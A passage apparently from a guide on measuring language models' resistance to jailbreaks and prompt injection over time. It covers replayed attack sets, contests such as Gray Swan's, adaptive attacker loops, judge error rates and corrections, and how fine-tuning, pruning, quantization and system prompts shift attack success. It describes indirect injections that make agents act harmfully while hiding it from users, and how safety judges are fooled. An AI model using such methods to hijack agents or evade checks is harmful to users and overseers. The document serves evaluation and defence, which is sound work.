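Attacks that have already worked need a second run before they can serve as a baseline in an anchor set. Jain and colleagues stored the inputs from 62 successful contests and replayed each sequence three times against the model it had originally worked on. Only 67% of the replays succeeded. An attack selected because it worked once may have succeeded partly by luck. A stricter success rule in the replays may also explain some of the shortfall.

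If the recipe tester saved the attacks that succeeded in March and treated them as 100% successful, a rerun in September might give 67% even if the assistant hadn't changed, which would look like a large improvement. The correct baseline is the success rate from rerunning the saved attacks in March.

The tester should remove an anchor item only if it has leaked or is faulty, for example because the request turns out not to break any rule. The tester then has to remove it from the earlier rounds too and recalculate their scores. Items that the model passes should stay in the set, because a later version may fail them and because removing them would raise the attack success rate on the remaining items.

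A whole set of attacks needs replacing when nearly every system passes nearly every item, because the set can no longer measure improvement. This happened to Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark, which grew out of a public contest in March and April 2025 in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models (Gray Swan, 2025). A VentureBeat comparison shows that Anthropic was still using the benchmark for Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, Anthropic had replaced it by the time of Claude Opus 5 in July, little more than a year after the contest, because Claude models had nearly saturated it.

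The replacement benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes figures showing that attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The lowest rate for another company's model was 16.5%, for Meta's Muse Spark. Most developers therefore have plenty of room to improve on the new benchmark, but it may soon be too easy for Anthropic's models.

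### The renewed set

The renewed set uses the same grid as the anchor set, but the tester fills it with current attacks, which can come from public collections, red-teaming contests and the product's own logs. *JailbreaksOverTime* describes a program that finds candidates in logs by combining each suspected jailbreak with several other harmful requests and checking whether a model complies. This method missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks in the data, while a detector retrained every week missed 0.2%. It is still useful for renewing the set because it caught some new kinds of attack that the detector missed.

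An important source for prompt injection is the public contest that Gray Swan ran and CAISI described. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attacked agents based on 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final message to the user. The organisers hid the models' names so that reputations wouldn't influence which models people attacked. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

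Published counts of the attempts differ. The paper gives more than 240,000 in its introduction and 272,000 in its abstract. Dziemian (2026) also gives 272,000 in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, and CAISI gives more than 250,000. The paper's exact count, after the team removed duplicates, is 271,588. Participants submitted 67,634 of those attempts for judging, and 8,648 succeeded. The overall success rate is therefore 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. The published rates for each model are based on attempts.

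These rates depend on who took part. The team found five families of nearly identical attacks that worked across several scenarios and models, and four of them each came from a single person. If those four people skipped the next contest, success rates might fall for every model. The attackers also had unusually good information, since they could see the conversation up to the point of attack and knew exactly which action to aim for.

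To make a reusable benchmark, the team sampled up to nine successful attacks for each pairing of model and scenario, 2,679 in total, and ran them against the 13 original models and two more. Success rates ranged from 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 53% for Qwen3 VL 235B. These rates are much higher than in the contest because every attack in the benchmark had already worked on at least one model.

Attacks transferred mostly from models with stronger safety training to weaker ones. The 44 attacks that beat Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that beat Qwen3 VL 235B worked on Opus 4.5, and only 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that an attack has to exploit a more general weakness to get past strong safety training, while simpler attacks are enough against weaker models. They acknowledge that participants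 could adapt an attack from one model for use on another, which may make transfer look more common than it is.

Jain and colleagues found a similar imbalance with attacks written by language models. Attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 replays, while attacks that had succeeded against Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

The tester needs to record which model each attack originally beat. A set drawn mostly from attacks on weak models can distinguish those models from one another, but it will give every strong model a score near zero. Most of the 2,679 attacks originally beat less robust models. For a robust target, the tester should include more attacks that have beaten other robust models. Attacks that beat the target itself are useful for finding old weaknesses, but they can't support a fair comparison with other systems, because the tester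 chose them for beating that target.

Gray Swan published the software for running the benchmark but kept the attacks private, except for 95 attacks on Qwen that worked on no closed model. Each participating developer received the attacks on its own models and on the open-weight ones, while the British and American government institutes received everything. This helps developers fix weaknesses, but a developer's later score on those attacks may partly reflect training on them. That is acceptable for a renewed set, whose items will be replaced anyway, but it would make an anchor set useless.

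Dziemian and colleagues plan to make quarterly updates by running further contests with new scenarios. In October 2026 Gray Swan announced another public red-teaming programme with AI developers, offering its largest prize pool so far.

The tester should retire each attack in a renewed set after a fixed number of rounds, perhaps three, whether or not it still works. If the tester retired only the attacks that had stopped working, the set would gradually fill with those the system resists worst, and the success rate would rise even if the system had not changed. Retired attacks that still work can move to the regression suite.

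Developers' own figures for prompt injection are hard to compare because the developers use different tests. In VentureBeat's 2026 comparison, Anthropic used Gray Swan's benchmark, an adaptive tool and its own browser test. OpenAI used an internal test with known attacks, Meta used AgentDojo, and Google had published no such test.

Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026, brings together independent results across 17 benchmarks. iAfrica reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon were the most resistant to prompt injection, with attackers succeeding within 15 attacks 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's models were close behind. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the most vulnerable, with a rate of 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

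Within 15 attempts, the best score in December was slightly worse than the 2.0% that Opus 5 achieved in July. This would show a decline in the best models only if both rounds had used the same attacks and scenarios.

Gray Swan also found that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure. Running through a list of attacks once can't reveal this, even if the list is up to date.

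### The adaptive attacker

An automated evaluator applies this pressure by using one language model to attack another. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GuardVal*, describe a loop that works as follows:

1. The attacking model turns a written safety guideline into a request that would break it, and builds a scenario around the request.
2. The target model replies.
3. The attacking model judges the reply. If the target has kept to the guideline, the attacking model uses that judgement to revise the scenario.
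4. A further step compares successive drafts and pushes for a bigger change if they have become repetitive.
5. The loop repeats until an attack succeeds, and the score is the number of rounds this took.

The team tried this on eight older models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, in ten areas of safety. On most of the models, the attacks failed in the first round and succeeded later. For current systems, the loop also needs a maximum number of rounds, because the attacks may never succeed on some of them. If the limit is 15, the tester should report those cases as "not broken within 15 rounds" rather than record that they took 15 rounds to break.

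Zhang and colleagues warn that scores from two tests generated in this way aren't directly comparable, because one test may simply have been harder. Their remedy is to have every model attack every other one. If R(B, A) is the average number of rounds that model B needs to break model A, and there are N models, then A's score is:

OSV(A) = 1/(N − 1) × Σ [R(B, A) − R(A, B)], summed over every other model B

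The first term rises when A is harder to break. The second rises when A breaks other models quickly, so a new version of A could get a higher safety score by becoming a better attacker, without becoming any harder to manipulate. The score can also change when somebody adds a model to the group. Using the first term alone, with the same attackers in every round, is better for tracking manipulability.

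A benchmark that Jain and colleagues presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) shows how much a test misses if it stops after the first attempt. Three models attacked and defended in every combination across 21 scenarios, in 945 contests total. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see the defender's earlier replies, while the defender had no memory of earlier rounds.

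| Defender | Attacks that succeeded in round 1 | Attacks that succeeded within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising at round 15, so the reported figures are not upper limits. The abstract Jain and colleagues submitted to the conference gives a somewhat higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%, so anyone comparing a new result with this benchmark should state which version they used.

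An attacker with 15 tries would do better than one with a single try even if it learned nothing, so the team tested how much the learning mattered. On three scenarios, attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the replies succeeded in 13 of 36 contests, while attackers that also had 15 attempts but could not see that history succeeded in none of 36. The experiment was small, but it suggests that repeating independent attacks works much less well than adapting them.

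In another experiment, with Opus as the attacker, the attack success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defender had a memory of the earlier rounds. A test plan should therefore state whether the attacker may start a new conversation after each failure, as most users of a public chat assistant can.

### The attacker as part of the instrument

A success rate from an adaptive test depends on the attacker as much as on the target, as the full results of the 945 contests show. Each figure is the share of 105 contests that the attacker won within 15 rounds.

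| Attacker | Against Claude Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.3% | 15.2% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.9% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.7% | 6.7% | 22.9% |

Opus 4.6 appears five times easier to manipulate when another copy of Opus attacks it than when GPT-5.4 does. The attacker also affects how targets compare. Gemini looks exactly as robust as GPT-5.4 when GPT-5.4 is the attacker, but more than three times easier to break than GPT-5.4 when Gemini is.

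A more capable model is not necessarily a better attacker. In GuardVal's misinformation tests, GPT-3.5 needed one round on average to break GPT-4, while GPT-4 needed 3.3 rounds to break another copy of itself and the small model Vicuna-7b needed 13 to break GPT-4. Such differences arise partly because some models refuse to help with an attack. Llama 2 sometimes declined to give feedback on a failed attempt, which forced a restart and made the attack take longer. If a developer trains its model to refuse such requests, every target may look safer when a tester uses the new version as the attacker.

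The program around the attacking model also affects how often attacks succeed. Jain and colleagues held an open competition in which every team used the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, but wrote its own attack program. Success rates differed by up to 23 percentage points between programs.

Using several attackers makes the test less dependent on how any one of them attacks. Together, the three models in the 945 contests found between 1.7 and 2.2 times as many distinct successful attacks as the best of them found alone. But they also had three times as many contests, so this doesn't show that three attackers are better than one given the same total number of contests.

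Suppose the recipe tester's attacker succeeds on 8% of goals in March. Over the summer, the company that supplies the attacking model replaces it with a new version. In September, the success rate is 16%. The assistant may have become weaker, the attacker may have become stronger, or both. The tester can investigate by running the old and new attackers on a reference target, such as an open-weight model stored with fixed settings. If the new attacker does much better there too, a stronger attacker probably explains at least part of the rise.

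However, testers can't calculate an exact correction from the reference target. In the table, replacing GPT-5.4 with Opus as the attacker multiplies the success rate by five against Opus, by about three against Gemini and by a little over two against GPT-5.4. A tester who divided the September figure by the improvement on the reference target could easily correct by too much or too little.

Keeping one attacker unchanged for the whole series is safer, and an open-weight model is the best choice because no supplier can withdraw or alter it. A second attacker, the strongest available at the time, can run alongside it. The unchanged attacker shows whether the target has become easier to manipulate, and the strongest one gives a better idea of the current danger.

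For each attacking model, the record should include its version and settings, its instructions, the program around it, and what it could see of earlier attempts. It should also include the maximum number of rounds, the amount of text used, and the number of times the attacker refused. For human attackers, the record should include their experience, tools and hours, and whether they had seen the results of earlier rounds.

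## Checking the judge

A new attacking model or the judge can change a score even if the target stays the same. A judge that agreed with people last year may make more mistakes this year, even if it hasn't changed, because a new model writes its replies in a different style.

### How testers build and validate a judge

The simplest judge searches the reply for a list of stock refusals, such as "I'm sorry", and records a failed attack if it finds one. *SceneJailEval*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues, describes more elaborate judges. Some teams train a classifier on labelled examples, and others give a general-purpose language model written instructions and ask it for a verdict. Some have a model rate several qualities of the reply, such as how specific and how believable it is, and combine the ratings. The paper's own judge sorts each exchange into one of 14 kinds of harm and then applies criteria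 for that kind. For example, it checks professional advice for risk warnings.

Each judge design has its own weaknesses. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) reports that changing the presentation while keeping the harmful content intact fooled every general-purpose model tested as a judge, but did not fool a trained classifier.

To validate a judge, people label a sample of replies using the same success rule, and the tester compares their labels with the judge's verdicts. The important figures are sensitivity, which is the share of successful attacks that the judge identifies, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes.

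Overall accuracy can make a useless judge look good. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared several judges on 330 replies, of which 257 were failed attacks. (This is a different team from the Huang and colleagues who studied decoding settings.) A judge that always answered "no, the attack failed" would have been right 77.9% of the time. One published method had that same accuracy and found none of the 73 successful attacks.

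Judges also differ in which mistakes they make. Timm and colleagues checked FAR.AI's judge against 600 human labels and found 89.0% agreement, with far more misses than false alarms. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, found the reverse for their group of judges. Out of 1,148 replies in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the judge counted 212 refusals as compliance and made 10 mistakes in the other direction. The average success rate was 47.7% using the judge's labels and 30.1% using human labels. The last row of this table is calculated from those figures.

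| Judge used by | Real successes missed | Failed attacks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Timm and colleagues | 23.6% | 2.3% |
| Maple and colleagues | 16.4% | 37.9% |
| *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* | about 3% | about 26% |

These figures are not a ranking of the judges, because each team tested its judge on different replies, but they show how much a judge's errors can affect a headline result. If FAR.AI's judge missed 23.6% of successes for every model and domain, a jailbreak that worked on 95% of requests would score about 73%, just below the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak. The actual error rates varied by model and domain, but some universal jailbreaks may still have gone uncounted.

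The MLCommons figures show why the labelled sample has to resemble the whole test. If the judge had flagged 37.9% of all safe replies as unsafe, the benchmark's overall unsafe rate under attack would have been at least 37.9%, but it was 18.65%. Unless that rate was already corrected for the judge's errors, the labelled replies must have been harder to judge than the rest.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

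*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tests judges on the kind of replies that jailbreaks produce. The researchers used 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests to attack four open-weight models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five attacks (the paper says "four" in one place): plain requests with repeated sampling, mass resampling with random variation, rewriting by a second model, an automated optimiser, and a version of the optimiser guided by a judge's scores.

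A judge called StrongREJECT then scored every reply, and people labelled only replies it flagged as harmful. Of the 6,642 labelled replies, the researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. When they reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the verdicts. Labels ran from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or above counted as harmful, even if the reply's instructions would not have worked.

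People rated 1,437 of the replies harmful and 5,205 harmless, or 22% and 78%. The paper swaps these percentages, but the counts are probably right, because it also says that labels become rarer from 1 to 5. By those counts, nearly four in five of the flagged replies were false alarms, even under a fairly lenient definition of harm. This isn't StrongREJECT's general error rate, because the researchers chose the mix of attacks and models in the sample.

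The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the replies, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the text and 53% according to a figure caption. It varied in three ways:

- **By attack and model together.** HarmBench's judge was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests, but 58% of Gemma 3 27B's.
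- **By model.** Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge.
- **By topic.** Accuracy differed between kinds of harm and between individual requests. Keeping only the 41 requests that the judges handled best raised the average to 70%.

Moving the cut-off between harmful and harmless did not solve the problem. On Llama 3.1 8B, a judge called JailJudge scored a harmful reply higher than a harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

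The "coin flip" in the title applies only to replies that one judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged. The sample therefore includes few easy cases, such as plain refusals, which a judge would get right much more often. The study also measures false alarms far better than misses, because human labellers never saw the harmful replies that StrongREJECT rated safe. FAR.AI's 23.6% figure shows that misses can be common too.

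False alarms distort results most when an attacker has many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies at random, a request that never succeeds has a 63% chance of appearing to succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Mass resampling, which makes up to 10,000 attempts, had the highest success rate of the attacks compared in the paper's main example, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged replies that were really harmful. This adjustment corrects for false alarms but does not account for harmful replies the judge missed.

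*Escaping Alignment* (2026) gives a larger example of the same problem. The success rate for one set of stored replies was 4.4%, 0.3% or 0.12%, depending on which of three sets of labels the researchers used. On the 20 hardest requests, almost all the jailbreaks one judge flagged were false positives. Subtracting the same amount from every request's success rate would therefore give the wrong answer. When measuring the success rate within k attempts, it is safer to have a person confirm at least one success for each request the judge counts as broken.

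### Using several judges

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because the judges seem to share weaknesses. In the Coin Flip study, the judges agreed almost unanimously on some requests and were wrong. When all the other judges had misjudged a reply, the remaining judge's accuracy fell as low as 17%.

*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models*, described earlier, used five judges from five companies and counted a success only if at least four agreed. It argues that because the panel was the same for every model, the panel's errors shift all the rates in the same direction and leave the gaps between models intact. I doubt this is safe to assume, because the judges in the Coin Flip study made different errors on different models. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges gave success rates that differed by about 30% on two of the models tested. The red-team panel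 also reviewed only attempts that an earlier stage had marked as possible successes, so it could remove false alarms but not recover successes that stage had missed.

### Correcting the measured rate

A tester who knows a judge's error rates can correct for them. The replies that the judge flags are the real successes it catches plus the failed attacks it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + false-positive rate × (1 − true rate)

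Solving for the true rate gives:

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction assumes the judge's sensitivity is higher than its false-positive rate, which means the judge does better than guessing.

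Suppose the recipe assistant's judge has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and it reports a success rate of 10%. The true rate is (0.10 − 0.05) / (0.90 − 0.05), or about 5.9%. Out of 500 replies, the judge has flagged 50, of which about 26 are real successes and 24 are false alarms. It has also missed about three successes.

The school then moves to a new model that is exactly as hard to manipulate. The new model tends to discuss a request at length before declining it, which raises the judge's false-positive rate to 0.08. The measured rate is now 12.8%, although the true rate is still 5.9%. Correcting the measured rate with the old error rates gives 9.2%, so the assistant still appears much easier to manipulate than before, and the tester can discover the mistake only by labeling the new model's responses.

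The correction also adds uncertainty, because the tester estimates the judge's error rates from a limited number of labels. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that accounts for this. If people had labelled 100 successful and 100 failed attacks, the 95% interval for the first example would run from 0% to about 11%. With 400 failed attacks, it would run from about 2% to 10%. When success rates are low, labels on failed attacks are the most useful, because most replies are failures.

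With so few flagged replies, it is simpler for people to read all of them, along with a random sample of the rest. Suppose they confirm 26 of the 50 flagged replies as successes and, in a random sample of 150 from the other 450, find one success the judge missed. That suggests about three misses in total, so the estimate is 29 successes out of 500, or 5.8%. This method doesn't depend on error rates from an earlier round or another model. Its weak point is the estimate of misses, which would double if the readers happened to find two instead of one.

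### Why error rates need checking for each model

Measuring a judge's errors once and reusing the measurements saves on labelling costs. Lee and colleagues show that this works even if the proportion of good and bad answers changes, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether an answer is actually good. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens when the errors also depend on which model wrote the answer.

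His example uses exam questions, but the same arithmetic applies to jailbreaks. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and a third model, Mistral Large, judged whether the answers were correct. Gemma was in fact slightly more accurate.

| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's |
|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points |
| Corrected with one shared set of error rates | −33.0 points |
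| Corrected with separate human labels for each model | +14.9 points |

The shared correction made the comparison worse than no correction, and its confidence interval excluded the true answer. The judge was much worse at assessing Gemma than Qwen. Its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. The correction divides by this difference, so a small value greatly magnifies any mistake in the error rates.

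The last row uses a different method, which starts from the human labels and adjusts them using the judge's verdicts. It got the direction right but still exaggerated the gap. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's error rates for each model and making weaker claims when the judge is poor or its quality differs between models. For a series, this means rechecking the judge whenever the target system has a new model.

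### JailMeter

One way to reduce these errors is to remove material that might mislead the judge. A jailbroken model may surround its reply with a story, program code or disclaimers, or it may agree enthusiastically without ever answering. *JailMeter*, published in July 2026, therefore looks for evidence before it gives a verdict:

1. It divides the reply into short passages.
2. It extracts the passages that seem to answer the original request.
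3. It scores the extract for relevance and conciseness, and revises it until the combined score stops improving.
4. A final step reads only the extract and decides whether it fully answers the request.

Huang and colleagues report that JailMeter was 97.27% accurate on their 330 human-labelled replies, finding 69 of the 73 real successes and wrongly flagging 5 of the 257 failures. The final step alone, without the extraction, was 87.88% accurate. A smaller model trained to imitate the whole process reached 95.15% with one call per verdict, compared with about ten for the full version.

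This is a good result on a difficult set, since the team had removed replies with obvious refusal phrases. But every reply came from GPT-4o-mini, so the test doesn't measure how well JailMeter judges replies in another model's style. The team still used the smaller version to compare 12 target models. For attacks that take several messages, the labelled set, JailMeter-Eva, covers only the final reply, so it doesn't test whether JailMeter would detect harmful instructions given a little at a time.

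JailMeter's accuracy also depends on the language model that carries out its steps. The team tried four models on the same 330 replies. The last two columns of this table are calculated from the published error figures.

| Model inside JailMeter | Accuracy | Replies counted as successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.3% | 74 | 22.4% |
| GPT-4o | 91.2% | 82 | 24.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.0% | 62 | 18.8% |
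| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79.4% | 5 | 1.5% |

The human labels give a rate of 22.1%. GPT-4o is more capable than GPT-4o-mini but was a less accurate judge here. The team saw a more extreme case when GPT-5.1 applied StrongREJECT's written instructions and found no successes. Testers should therefore treat a judge as new whenever its model changes, even if the instructions stay the same.

### Keeping a judge and replacing it

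For a test that runs for several years, I'd use this procedure:

1. **Freeze the judge.** Fix its model version, instructions and settings. As with the attacking model, an open-weight one is best.
2. **Store every transcript.** Keep the full conversation and each judge's separate verdict, as well as the final score.
3. **Label a fresh sample in every round and for every new model.** Include flagged and unflagged replies, and hide the judge's verdict and the model's name from the labellers. Mix in some replies from earlier rounds to check whether the labellers have become stricter or more lenient.
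4. **Report the errors with the result.** Give the raw rate, the corrected rate, the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and the number of labels behind them.
5. **Rescore the old transcripts when the judge changes.** Run the new judge on every earlier round and publish both sets of scores.

Freezing the judge keeps its rules the same, but its error rates can still change. New models reply in new styles, and new attacks can produce replies that the judge can't assess. Maple and colleagues ran twelve attacks but left one out of their results because of a limitation in their judges. A tester who keeps an old judge for too long may have to leave out new attacks too, or accept unchecked verdicts.

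A small sample may not show whether the judge makes more errors on one model than on another. If people label 100 failed attacks from each of two models and find that the judge wrongly marked five as successful for one model and eight for the other, the difference could easily be due to chance. The tester needs more labels before concluding that the judge works equally well on both.

A new judge's scores can't be compared with earlier ones unless the tester also uses it to rescore the old replies. Suppose the old judge gave 10% in March and a new one gives 7% in September. If the new judge also gives 7% on the March transcripts, the assistant has probably not improved. Fiedler points out that running a new judge on replies people have already labelled gives its error rates on the older models without more labelling. If a panel of judges is used, storing each judge's verdicts also lets the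 tester change the voting rule later. The red-team study kept all of its judges' verdicts for this purpose.

Rescoring works less well for adaptive attacks, because each attack may have stopped when the old judge scored an attempt as a success. Suppose the old judge scored the third of 15 allowed attempts as a success, and the new judge scores it as a failure. The attacker might have succeeded on one of the remaining 12 attempts, but the transcript ends at the third. Counting the attack as a failure could make the old system look safer than it was, so the tester should rerun the attack on the old system if it is still available.

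An attack that uses a judge's scores to improve itself may also learn to produce replies that the judge wrongly flags. A different judge should therefore decide the final score.

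## Deciding which changes call for a new test

A company that runs a chat assistant may change something every week. Under the specification for the recipe assistant, a full test takes up to 14,700 messages plus human labelling, so the school can't run one after every edit. It needs a list of changes that call for a new test and a rule for how much to test after each one.

The size of a change to a model is a poor guide to how much it affects how easily the model can be manipulated, so testing large changes thoroughly and small ones lightly is an unreliable rule.

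### New weights, fine-tuning and compression

A new model version has new weights, the numbers it learns in training. It may be easier to manipulate than the old one, as Fable 5.1 was in the red-team study of the Claude models.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of examples, often to teach it a company's style or subject. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers trained Llama 3.1 until it refused every harmful request in their test. Fine-tuning it on 100 harmless, general-purpose examples then raised the attack success rate from 0% to 67%, almost as high as the 68% reached with 5,000 examples. The researchers had done the safety training themselves, and a commercial model might be more resistant.

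Fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety even when a check finds no harmful content in the examples. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) describes earlier work in which examples with lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety the most. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) cites similar work on harmless examples that resemble harmful ones in the model's internal representations.

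Compression makes a model cheaper to run. Pruning removes some of the weights, and quantization stores each weight less precisely, often in 4 bits instead of 16. *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025) reports jailbreak success rates for ordinary pruning. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compares three small models with their 4-bit copies.

| Compression | Model | Before | After |
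|---|---|---|---|
| SparseGPT pruning, half the weights | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 17.3% |
| SparseGPT pruning, two of every four weights | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| Pruning the smallest half of the weights | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.7% | 5.7% |
| 4-bit copy, jailbreak prompts | Llama 3.2 3B | 45.0% | 34.8% |
| 4-bit copy, harmful requests with the start of a compliant reply already in place | Qwen2.5 3B | 18.0% | 24.2% |

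All three pruning methods removed half the weights, but their effects on how often manipulation succeeded ranged from a small fall to a threefold rise. The fall doesn't show that pruning made the model safer, because that version also scored zero on programming and school mathematics tests and may have been too damaged to help anyone.

The two 4-bit copies moved in opposite directions, and Kaya's third model showed no significant change. Llama's copy also refused more harmless requests written like jailbreaks, so it had not become better at recognising harm. For Qwen, human labels suggested a larger rise of about 19 points, with a 95% interval from 6 to 33. When Kaya replaced the rounding errors with random ones of the same size, the average effect was close to zero. The effect therefore depends on the particular errors in each copy, so a tester has to compare every compressed copy with its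 original.

Good general performance is no substitute for that comparison. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examined 51 combinations of model and storage format. In nine of them, refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points while the quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same or improved. Seven of those nine were among the 11 combinations that used AWQ or GPTQ, two popular 4-bit formats. A third format, Q4_K_M, changed refusals by less than three points, and Kaya also found no shift with it. Neither study tested a model larger than about 7 billion parameters.

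*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that safety in models that also read images dropped sharply as pruning increased from 30% to 50% of the weights. Storing the weights in 4 bits preserved refusals better. A developer who found no problem at 30% pruning could therefore be badly wrong to assume the model is still safe at 50%.

### System prompts, filters and tools

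A system can become much easier or harder to jailbreak even when its weights stay the same. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, ran one small model, Gemma 3 4B, with 100 different system prompts. The success rate of attacks ranged from 22.1% to 79.6%. Most edits to a real system prompt are probably smaller than the differences between those 100 prompts, but nobody can tell from the wording alone which edits matter.

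A prompt that looks safer can also make a model less useful. When Helm and colleagues added an example of a refusal to each message, the share of harmless requests that models answered fell from 73% to 41% by one judge's count. Tests of a new system prompt should therefore include harmless requests.

A safety score can come entirely from filters, as it did for two models in AIR-BENCH Live, so changing a filter can undo the score. Amy Chang of Cisco told Help Net Security that such guardrails reduce risk but don't eliminate it (*Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*). Testers should therefore test the filter both alone and together with the model.

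New tools and input types give attackers new ways to reach the model. An assistant that can't browse the web can't read instructions on a web page, so its old test has no items for that attack. If it gains a browser, its score on the old test may stay the same while the assistant becomes much easier to hijack. New input types can have a similar effect. Mitra's success rates rose when the Gemma family gained image input.

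Memory can make a model easier or harder to manipulate. In one of Jain and colleagues' experiments, a defender with memory of earlier rounds was harder to break. But memory that lasts between conversations could store an instruction planted by an attacker, so it needs its own test.

### Settings and Cisco's study of 15 models

The clearest evidence that a setting can matter comes from Cisco, which sells AI security products and has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection. Its paper *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) reports tests of 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Each model received 2,006 single-message attacks, or 30,090 in total. The tests also included 6,986 attacks in 1,456 longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the replies.

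The 15 include xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast twice, once with its reasoning mode off and once with it on.

| Model | Single messages | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |

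Switching reasoning on cut the success rate of conversational attacks on Grok by almost 45 percentage points. The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance, because each model faced about 470 such attacks on average. Help Net Security describes reasoning as off by default, so customers who never changed the setting had the version that was easier to manipulate. But Cisco compared only one model in both modes, so the result doesn't show that reasoning protects models in general.

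The same switch lowered the single-message rate by only 10 points, so a tester who used single messages alone would have noticed the improvement but greatly underestimated it. In eight of the 15 models, the two rates differed by more than 15 points, and Amazon's three Nova models did better in conversations than with single messages. The two tests used different attacks, which may explain part of these gaps, but neither test can replace the other.

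Cisco also grouped the conversation attacks into five strategies. Average success rates ranged from 20% for gradual escalation to 30% for role-play. Within each strategy, the most and least vulnerable models were about 80 to 89 percentage points apart. A change to a model could therefore affect the success rate of one strategy much more than another, and an average over all five might not show the difference.

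Conley and Chang propose holding a release for review if the success rate of any of the three most successful attack procedures or content types rises by more than 3 points. They chose 3 because the margin of error for each model's overall single-message success rate was at most 2.11 points. But the difference between two such rates has a margin of about 3 points, and the margin for a single procedure is larger because it has far fewer prompts than the whole test. The rule would therefore probably hold many releases because of chance alone.

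The study has other limits. It tested models without the system prompts and filters of real products, and it deliberately included many prompts that were likely to work. The analysis reused existing success labels without rechecking them. The study also covers a single point in time, so it shows how much a setting can matter but not how any of these models changed.

### Silent changes behind an unchanged name

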